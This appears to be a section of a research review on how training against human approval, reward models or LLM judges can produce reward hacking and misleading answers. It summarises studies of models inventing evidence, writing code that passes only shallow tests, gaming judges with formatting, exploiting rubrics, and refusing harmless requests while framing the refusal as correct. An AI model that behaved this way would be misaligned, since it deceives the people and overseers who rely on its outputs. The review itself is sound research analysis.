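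More useful traces also helped weak models catch errors in competition math, but not in law-school logic questions, where they mainly reduced false alarms. Among traces with correct answers, reward models did not score the more useful ones higher, so ordinary training on those scores would do little to encourage useful traces. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, who may need something different from a trace.

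### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues proposed avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn its work into a solution that people can read. Kim and Lee built a version of this in February 2026. They trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7B, only for correctness and then froze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions, and a smaller verifier, based on Qwen2-1.5B, scores the rewritten versions.

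The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. As in OpenAI's game, the verifier trains on solutions from both roles.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
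| Ordinary game, reproduced with the same models | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The design nearly guarantees this, because the translator doesn't have to solve anything. The ordinary game kept only about a quarter of the solver's gain here, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee's reproduction differed in several ways, including the models and the training algorithm, and they suggest that the prover may also have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. Giving it that room might recover some of the lost accuracy without a separate solver.

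Separating the two jobs creates a new difficulty for error detection, because the translator has to write up the solver's mistakes too. Ideally, its version of a wrong solution would make the error easy to see, but Kim and Lee's reward doesn't encourage this. When the solver is wrong, a version that scores below average gets −2, while one that scores above average loses only the amount by which it exceeds the average. That amount is at most about 1.7, because the scores are standardized within groups of four. Versions of a wrong solution that are more convincing than average therefore always get a higher reward than the less convincing ones.

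The published examples raise another doubt. In one problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver must find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's solution lists 42 books, then 3 × 42 = 126, and ends with 168. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but ends with 126. Kim and Lee observe that the faithful solutions became shorter and more structured, but this one has lost the addition that would show a reader why 168 is right and 126 is wrong. They ran no test with people and list human evaluation first among their plans for future work.

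## Training on predicted human approval: a disputed result

The rewards in OpenAI's prover-verifier game depended on known answers, but developers have no answer key for most of what people ask. Instead, they often train a model to write what people would approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models this way and tested whether people could spot their wrong answers. People accepted many more wrong answers from the models after this training than before it. A later reanalysis found faults in the training setup, so it is unclear whether ordinary training would have the same effect.

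### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model trains against a reward model that predicts people's ratings, as CriticGPT did. Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards:

- The oracle reward is what the developer really wants, in this case a correct answer. Measuring it can take several experts with no time limit.
- The human reward is the verdict of one person with limited time.
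- The training reward is a cheap automatic stand-in for the human reward. It is the only one that the model trains on.

People can often notice reward hacking that raises only the training reward, such as when a summarizer trained on an automatic score writes barely readable summaries. But a reward model trained on people's ratings may also learn the raters' weaknesses, such as a liking for rhetorical arguments. A model that exploits those weaknesses will also get higher ratings from people, who will approve more wrong answers. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry, to distinguish it from cases where researchers prompt or train a model to deceive.

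### Two tasks and 45 evaluators

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). The model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-2-7B on this task. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

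The second task used APPS, a set of hard programming problems, and the model Deepseek-Coder-7B. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to the rest. They based this rule on a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule predicted people's verdicts better than true correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 versus 0.49), and nearly as well as one person's verdict predicted another's (0.63).

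The researchers screened out recruits who were careless or agreed with everything, which left 35 of 45 for the reading task and 10 of 20 for the programming task. The reading group were freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programming group were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

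### More approval without more correct answers

The table shows the changes from the starting models to the trained ones. Approval is the share of all answers that people accepted, and the error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong.

| Training reward | Approval | Error rate | Wrong answers accepted | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
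| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. A developer relying on human ratings would have concluded that all three models had improved.

Wen and colleagues calculated the last two columns only from questions that both the starting model and the trained one got wrong. Otherwise the rates could have changed just because the two models failed on different questions, some of which are harder to check. The restriction is especially useful for the reading task, which has only two options. If both models are wrong, they must have picked the same option, so only their arguments differ, much as in JUPE. The restriction is less useful for the programming task, because two wrong programs can differ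 in every line.

The sampling method left about 100 such questions per comparison. If each answer received one judgment, the increases of 18 to 24 points are uncertain by about 13 points either way. Both reading comparisons used the same starting model, yet people accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers in one and 46.7% in the other, which suggests how much the rate varies with the questions and evaluators. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the reading comparisons and for 90% in programming. All three increases are statistically significant, though the one in programming only barely (p = 0.049).

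These people did not simply become readier to accept answers. Accepting a wrong answer raises both approval and the error rate, while accepting a right one raises approval and lowers the error rate. If a share p of the answers is right before and after training, the changes in acceptance are therefore

right answers accepted: (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2p

wrong answers accepted: (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2(1 − p)

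About half the answers were right in the reading task and about 35% in programming. With the task-specific reward model, acceptance of right answers fell by about 10 points, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 22. With the general reward model, acceptance rose by about 2 points for right answers and 17 for wrong ones. In programming, acceptance of right answers stayed about the same and acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 22 points. Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers, whereas JUPE's plausible explanations made judges accept more answers of both kinds. So d' must have fallen here, along with the catch rate. With the task-specific reward model, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

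The training reward seems to be responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models got more answers right and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading task, acceptance rose less partly because the arguments were unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection.

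### How wrong answers got past people

On the reading task, the starting model's errors were often easy to spot. Its arguments supported one option and then concluded in favor of the other, or relied on invented evidence unrelated to the question. The trained models also invented evidence, but it was relevant, and their arguments were consistent. In one case, a model made up statistics about open-access publishing, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Other arguments quoted the passage selectively or contained subtle errors about cause and effect.

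The evaluators could have looked for the evidence in the passage, but they had only three minutes, and reading all of it would have taken about 15. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they weren't putting in less effort.

Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Some wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five tests the evaluator wrote, even when they did worse on the full set of tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and fooled the evaluator, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% and did not fool the evaluator. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on testing. These programs contained fewer of the slips that evaluators looked for first, such as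 reading past the end of a list.

These programs misled people in a different way from the invented quotes. They passed simple tests because they did work on simple inputs, but evaluators wrongly assumed that they also worked on other inputs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds against 540) and tried slightly more varied tests, but still caught fewer errors.

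### Information missing from the training

Before writing *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this work. When they ran the original code for the reading task, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time. They therefore examined the code and found several problems.

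Both reward models received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not distinguish invented quotes from real ones. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without passages. A model trained against either one received little extra reward for accuracy unless true arguments happened to sound better.

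The code cut the passage to fewer than 500 tokens, so the model in training saw only the start. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the cut versions lacked enough information to answer the question. A model that answered the remaining questions perfectly and guessed on the others would be right only about 57% of the time. Training on true correctness did improve the model, so it had some room to learn, but probably not much. A model that has to support its answer with evidence from text it hasn't seen will almost inevitably make some up.

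The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why people found them hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would still be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the effect. Even without the cut text, the reward gave the model an incentive to pass simple tests and neglect the rest. The programming result is therefore less affected by these faults than the reading results are, although it rests on only ten evaluators.

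Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper never mentions the missing information. The original paper's appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the list was abbreviated.

### What happened with the full passages

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three comparisons, the reading task with the general reward model. With the original setup, they got the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped slightly. They then made three changes:

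- They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training.
- They replaced Llama 2, which cannot take in passages this long, with Llama 3.1.
- They had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's prompt.

The reward rose again, but this time accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but went back to the missing and shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages account for most of the gain. But reward hacking disappeared in that run as well, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or the older prompts. They didn't test which, partly because each run took eight GPUs about three days.

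No people judged the answers in these runs. The dataset's answer key determined accuracy, and the reward model's score was the only measure of how convincing the arguments were. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model would have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people, and they define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy. By that definition, a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance is not reward hacking. Yet it could still be winning approval with more convincing wrong answers, which is the problem Wen and colleagues describe.

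The 72% accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows how often people would catch the remaining errors. If false acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study, then per 100 answers people would accept about 20 of the 28 wrong ones after training, compared with about 24 of 51 before. They would miss fewer errors overall, despite catching a much smaller share of them.

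### The reply and what still stands

The December 2025 forum version of the reanalysis includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They describe their study as a model organism, meaning a problem created on a small scale so that researchers can study it, and say that flawed reward models were part of the design. They never prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded deception directly, so they still consider the deception unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long document. They add that popular training software commonly cuts text to fit, and that many companies can't afford to train on long passages as the leading laboratories do.

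The reply shows that the setup was not meant to produce deception, but it is weaker evidence that the setup was typical. The original paper presented its method as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues also point out that in the earlier experiments the paper drew on, judges who couldn't see the passage had other help, such as a tool that checked quotes, while the reward models here had none. A developer training a model to answer questions about documents would normally try to let both that model and the reward model read the documents.

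The reanalysis does not change the human results. People accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, including on the reading task, where they had the passage in front of them. Arguments that a model learned to write for a reader without the passage therefore also worked on hurried readers who had it. The missing passage is thus relevant to LLM judges, which often lack the evidence too, as in Hou and colleagues' study of citations. It is still unclear how much training misleads people when the reward model can check the evidence.

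Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives separate evidence of the risk. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and true but misleading statements. The satisfaction ratings don't show how often people would have caught the false claims.

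Training can also make the average error harder to catch without making any answer more persuasive, because it may remove the obvious errors first. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had five volunteers check each claim about an image within 20 seconds. They called a false claim obvious if at least four people caught it. They called it elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. They then trained models on correct answers alone. One model's error rate fell from 47% to 19% on questions involving obvious errors, but only from 67% to 43% on those involving elusive ones. If the two kinds of question were equally common, elusive errors would rise from 59% to 69% of the model's mistakes.

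Pang and colleagues also tried a larger penalty for wrong answers to questions that people had found hard to check. This raised accuracy on the elusive questions further, to 65%. In a blind test, ten people judged 100 false image descriptions from each version of the model. They caught 70% of the starting model's false descriptions and a larger share of those from the model trained with the larger penalty. This training used records of which errors people had missed, while the training of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' study did not.

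## Models trained to score well with LLM judges

Many developers now take the reward directly from an LLM judge instead of from a reward model trained on people's ratings or votes, which Wen and colleagues used for the reading task. In studies from 2026, the judge's scores usually rose during this training. To check whether the answers had also improved, researchers compared the judge's scores with known answers or a stronger judge's scores, and hardly ever with people's judgments.

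### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give a score immediately. They measured quality with another model, gpt-oss-120b, which they call the gold-standard judge and which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to copy its scores, and trained the reasoning judges to copy its written reasoning as well. They then trained three small models on rewards from these smaller judges and used gpt-oss-120b to score the models' answers.

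Every model trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the highest possible score with their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the fall. Models trained against reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters kept improving according to both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning judges did not help as much if they had 1.7 billion parameters, reasoned very briefly or had not been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

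Testing the judges on existing answers would not have predicted this. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed slightly more closely with gpt-oss-120b than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

The improvement was also misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the smaller reasoning judge. The model consistently refused harmless requests and added text presenting the refusal as the right response. gpt-oss-120b kept giving these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against them.

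The outputs also scored well with GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. In creative writing, the small Llama model beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 did. On the benchmark's hard prompts it won only 39% of comparisons, but a version trained against a pairwise judge won 86%, about the same as OpenAI's o3.

The reasoning judges may have picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a model that learned to exploit the judges also learned to exploit gpt-oss-120b. That wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, was also fooled. Someone who asked for an essay would presumably notice if they didn't get one, so this looks like a weakness that people don't share, though Liu and colleagues did not test that with human raters.

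### Self-play without a reference answer

In the July 2026 study *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model wrote several answers to each school math problem, judged them without a reference answer, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Over five rounds on a smaller sample, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

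The number of wrong answers barely changed, but the wrong answers became more convincing, including to judges not used in training. The catch rates and d' below are calculated from one run's published rates.

| Judge | Catch rate before → after | d' before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 34.9% → 9.4% | 1.41 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.5% → 16.7% | 1.38 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.1% → 23.4% | 1.43 → 0.76 |
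| Gemma-3-12B | 23.6% → 8.2% | 1.18 → 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% → 43.2% | 0.72 → 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 56.2% → 44.8% | 0.83 → 0.22 |

In JUPE, the answers were fixed, and plausible explanations mainly lowered the judges' c (their threshold for accepting an answer). When the model was trained to score well with judges, d' (their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) also fell sharply, because training changed the answers and the extra acceptances went to wrong ones. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in people. Rewarding the model for satisfying all three judges at once didn't help, and a Qwen3-14B judge left out of the reward accepted wrong answers even more often.

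In a control run, the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, and the inflation disappeared, so the judge's reward was the cause. But that reward doesn't always cause inflation. When Gemma-3-12B was both writer and judge, the pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

The study's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer assesses whether the answer in front of it looks right. Suppose it instead solved the problem independently and accepted only matching answers. It could then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

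false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

where the accuracy is for the problems that the other model got wrong. The judge's 93% accuracy, mentioned earlier, puts the ceiling at 7%. Yet when told to recompute the answer with the proposed one in view, it accepted 72% of wrong answers, so its recalculation can't have been independent of what it had seen. Writing down its own answer first removed nearly all of these false acceptances. Used as a training reward, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the model's accuracy didn't improve either.

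The study measures inflation as the judge's pass rate minus the true accuracy, so it can't exceed 1 − accuracy. Inflation was large partly because the researchers had stopped the model from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. With full reasoning, the model started at 84% accuracy and inflation was only 8.6 points, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

In September, Gozel (2026, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*) tested the answer-first remedy on code. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of programs, and the two that scored best on visible tests and with a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, became the starting point for the next batch. This process selects programs without training the model. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored well but failed hidden tests, typically because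 they merged 1–2 with 3–4, which do not touch. When Opus first committed to its own solution, no program did this in either run.

On a second task, parsing durations, the remedy raised the number of highly scored but faulty programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because Opus's own solution was wrong and programs with the same mistake now matched it. Two further tasks were too easy to show any effect. On the range task, a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs out of 96. Haiku solved that task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in only one of three, so the remedy's success with Opus may have been partly luck.

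Opus's rationale for one perfect score quoted the faulty line and described it as merging 1–2 with 3–4, "as specified". A programmer who read the rationale alongside the specification might well have spotted the bug despite the misleading score.

### Formatting and factual accuracy

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a training run, part of a larger project, in which a model misled a judge that had the reference answers. Such a judge should be harder to mislead, since it only has to compare two short answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on factual questions, with GPT-4o comparing its answers to the reference answers. After about 400 steps, the scores GPT-4o gave jumped, including on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the training had not used.

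On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the trained model's responses correct, but only 6.7% of all the model's responses contained the reference answer. About 85% of those marked correct did not contain it. (Su's summary wrongly gives 6.7% as the share of responses marked correct that contained the answer.) If we count every response without the reference answer as wrong, GPT-4o accepted about 40 of the trained model's 140 wrong responses, compared with 1 of the starting model's 138. The share of wrong responses that GPT-4o caught fell from 99% to 71%. Regrading the same responses five times gave almost the same results, so random variation in grading does not explain the drop.

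The trained model had started writing longer responses with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of invented context. To test whether formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add structure to other models' responses without changing the answers. On SimpleQA, this raised the starting model's score from 5.3% to 17.3%. But GPT-4o knows more facts than the small model and may have corrected some answers as it rewrote them. Su doesn't report how many rewritten responses contained the reference answer, so some of the gain could come from more correct answers. A stronger model's rewrites raised the score further, to 20.0%, which fits either explanation.

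The problem appeared in only one of 16 training runs, and it has not returned since Su switched to a much shorter judge prompt. The other 15 runs were fine with the old prompt, so this is only modest evidence that the new one helps. Su read outputs by hand but had no raters. People might also find the headings and context convincing, especially if they don't know the answer.

### Rubrics and the gap between two judges

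Most requests have no short reference answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then graded the same responses on the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated

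exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is "newly credited" if the training judge marked it as met but had not done so 25 steps earlier. With the weak judge, the exploitation rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged that the model's responses did not meet most of the newly credited criteria. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting a response that met half of a two-part criterion or only touched on the right topic.

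The rubrics' flaws remained even with a stronger judge. When the panel of three models had the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge over the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. It rated the trained model higher for completeness but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including content, and under 9% rewarded avoiding faults or getting facts right. A response could therefore gain reward by adding claims, and incorrect claims increased during training.

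Yang, Guo and colleagues tracked a similar gap in *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026). They trained a model using rewards from GPT-4o mini, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded it on separate benchmarks. On hard medical questions, the scores Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. They argue that the gap's growth matters more than its size. A judge that is always too generous adds a constant amount to its scores, which can't make them rise while the other judge's scores fall.

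Their remedy is to leave a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. All responses to a prompt are still scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable, but a trick that satisfies one criterion is no longer rewarded at every step. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the largest model (8 billion parameters). "Overcredited" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o mini marked as met but Claude did not.

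| Criteria left out | Claude's score, medicine | Overcredited, medicine | Claude's score, science | Overcredited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without it, so a developer who could track the stronger judge and stop at the peak would gain much less from dropout. Even with dropout, GPT-4o mini credited many criteria that Claude rejected, about three in ten in science and nearly four in ten in medicine. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together worked better than dropping each one independently. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time, whereas dropping them as a pair removes the requirement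 half the time.

The cause of the gap in these experiments is uncertain. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided that problem by creating the weakness themselves. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. The models learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in good responses. The gap can therefore be used to detect when hacking begins, at least when one of the two scores is known to lack the weakness.

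### What a stronger judge can miss

Outside such an experiment, nobody knows which of the training judge's weaknesses the stronger judge shares. In the self-play study, Qwen3-4B accepted 25 more of every 100 wrong answers after training than before. The gap between its acceptance rate and Qwen3-14B's grew only from 8 percentage points to 14, because Qwen3-14B also accepted about 19 more of every 100. A developer watching only that gap would have missed most of the increase. In Liu and colleagues' work with reasoning judges, the training judge's scores and the stronger judge's also rose together.

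LLM judges probably often share weaknesses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *From SFT to RL* (2026) reports that a model trained to detect software vulnerabilities kept its gains under a second judge of similar size. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on a quirk of the first judge, but correlated errors make it weaker evidence that they don't depend on a flaw both judges share.

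Strong judges can also contradict each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared rubric-trained models with the untrained model, using judges that were given no rubric. On science questions, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1%. Whether the training appears to have worked therefore depends on which judge is used.

The criteria can matter as much as the judge. In the same study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored medical responses on the kind of criteria used in training and on separate criteria written by physicians. Training raised the score on the first set from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. One response put the advice to call 911 after more than 2,000 characters of other text, which a frightened parent may not read through as a model does.

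A stronger judge may also catch errors that people would miss. Claude might reject a false medical claim because it knows the subject, while a patient without that knowledge might accept it. Even a correct verdict therefore doesn't measure how well the explanation helps a reader notice errors in the response.

### What people evaluated

No 2026 study seems to have had people look for errors in the outputs of a model trained against an LLM judge. The table shows how the main studies above checked their results.

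| Study | Check on the outputs | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 | The researchers read 100 outputs |
| *More Convincing, Not More Correct* | Known answers and other judges | No human evaluation |
| Gozel | Hidden program tests | No human evaluation |
| Su | Match with the reference answer | The author read outputs |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Panel of three models | Human graders served to check the panel, not the trained model |
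| Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No human evaluation |
| Wang and colleagues | Judge's score without the planted bonus | Five authors checked whether the shortcut was visible |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Physicians wrote criteria but did not score the outputs |

Where people did assess trained models, they compared the quality of the outputs. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans to the starting model's in 70% of their judgments. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), three evaluators per pair compared 30 pairs of research reports and preferred the rubric-trained model's, most clearly for factual support. In contrast to the failures above, both people and judges liked these outputs. But neither comparison tested whether people would notice a false claim, and the extra approval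 in Wen and colleagues' study went mostly to wrong answers.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a November study of customer-support agents, comes closer because its annotators flagged errors. But they did so to provide a standard for checking an LLM judge on 1,025 answers, not to show how well people catch a trained model's mistakes. An audit found 103 substantive errors that the judge had missed and 40 answers with omissions that the annotators had missed. In another 70 answers, the annotators had flagged errors only because their software garbled the currency symbols.

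## Debate: arguments selected by a model judge and read by people

An older experiment comes closer to testing whether explanations that persuade a model judge also help people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about the answers to questions, used a model judge to pick the most persuasive arguments, and then asked people which answer was right. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and reply to each other. In a consultancy, one model argues for a single answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions.

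A later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), includes a debate about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One model defends the true statement, that the government banned them, and the other defends the false statement, that the government funded research and gave up because such flights weren't viable. The second model argues that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist, but the first has already pointed out that Concorde carried passengers at supersonic speed. In a consultancy for the false statement, nobody would mention Concorde unless the reader thought to ask.

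*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. The main difference from ordinary use is that consultants in these experiments defend a wrong answer about half the time, much more often than a good model gives a wrong answer.

### Selecting arguments for a model judge

Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test in Wen and colleagues' study, and offered two answers to each question: the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters and consultants could read the whole story, but the judges, human or model, saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments. Arguments could include quotes from the story, and a program marked a quote as verified if it matched the text word for word. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds with the same total word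 limit.

The researchers did not train the debaters. They used best-of-16 selection instead:

1. The debater writes 16 drafts of its argument for the round.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, which cannot see the story, reads each draft beside a stock reply in which the opponent merely insists on its own answer.
3. The draft that GPT-4 Turbo finds most likely to win goes into the debate.

The model judge selects arguments for both sides in the same way, without using the correct answer, so the selection also makes the case for the wrong answer more persuasive.

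To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection or revision. Each got an Elo rating, as in chess:

share of debates won = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins 64% of debates, and one rated 200 points above wins 76%. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended right answers than wrong ones, and this gap was larger for more persuasive debaters. So when a model debated a copy of itself, the judge chose the right answer more often if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. With best-of-16 selection, model judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies, compared with 48% when they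 saw no arguments.

The underlying model affected a debater's rating more than selection did, so part of the trend in debates reflects better models. The trend was also weaker when a model other than the judge selected the drafts.

### What people chose, and why they went wrong

In the main human test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They chose wrongly in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In a separate batch without arguments, people chose wrongly about 40% of the time. Letting people ask the debaters questions made no difference to their accuracy.

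Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and the judges' explanations for all 161 wrong judgments. The table shows the main causes of the errors, and a judgment could have more than one.

| Cause | Wrong judgments in consultancies | Wrong judgments in debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer | 74% | – |
| Judge trusted such a consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
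| Model defending the right answer chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| Model defending the right answer did not properly answer its opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotes could not easily show the right answer | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the text or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |

A consultant with the wrong answer could quote passages that seemed to support it and leave out the ones that didn't. If the judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, either there was none or the consultant was hiding it. In a debate, the opposing debater could quote the missing passage. Most mistakes in debates happened because that debater failed to do so.

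These figures also give a range for how often people caught a consultant defending a wrong answer. At least 74% of the consultancy errors involved such a consultant. If half the consultancies defended wrong answers, people accepted between 33% and 44% of those answers, so they caught between 56% and 67%. In a debate, people rejected the wrong answer whenever they chose the right one, so they caught 88% of wrong answers.

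### Whether people saw more than one level of selection

Every argument in the main human test came from GPT-4 Turbo, with a model judge selecting the best of 16 candidates. The result shows that people can judge well when they read debates between arguments selected this way. Because the test included no unselected arguments for comparison, it can't show whether the selection helped them.

Before this test, the researchers ran seven smaller batches with people, some without selection. Accuracy in debates where people asked no questions stayed between 86% and 92% across these batches and the main test. But the researchers also changed the questions being debated in each batch, and sometimes the debater, the prompts, the selecting model or the word limits, so these results can't isolate the effect of selection.

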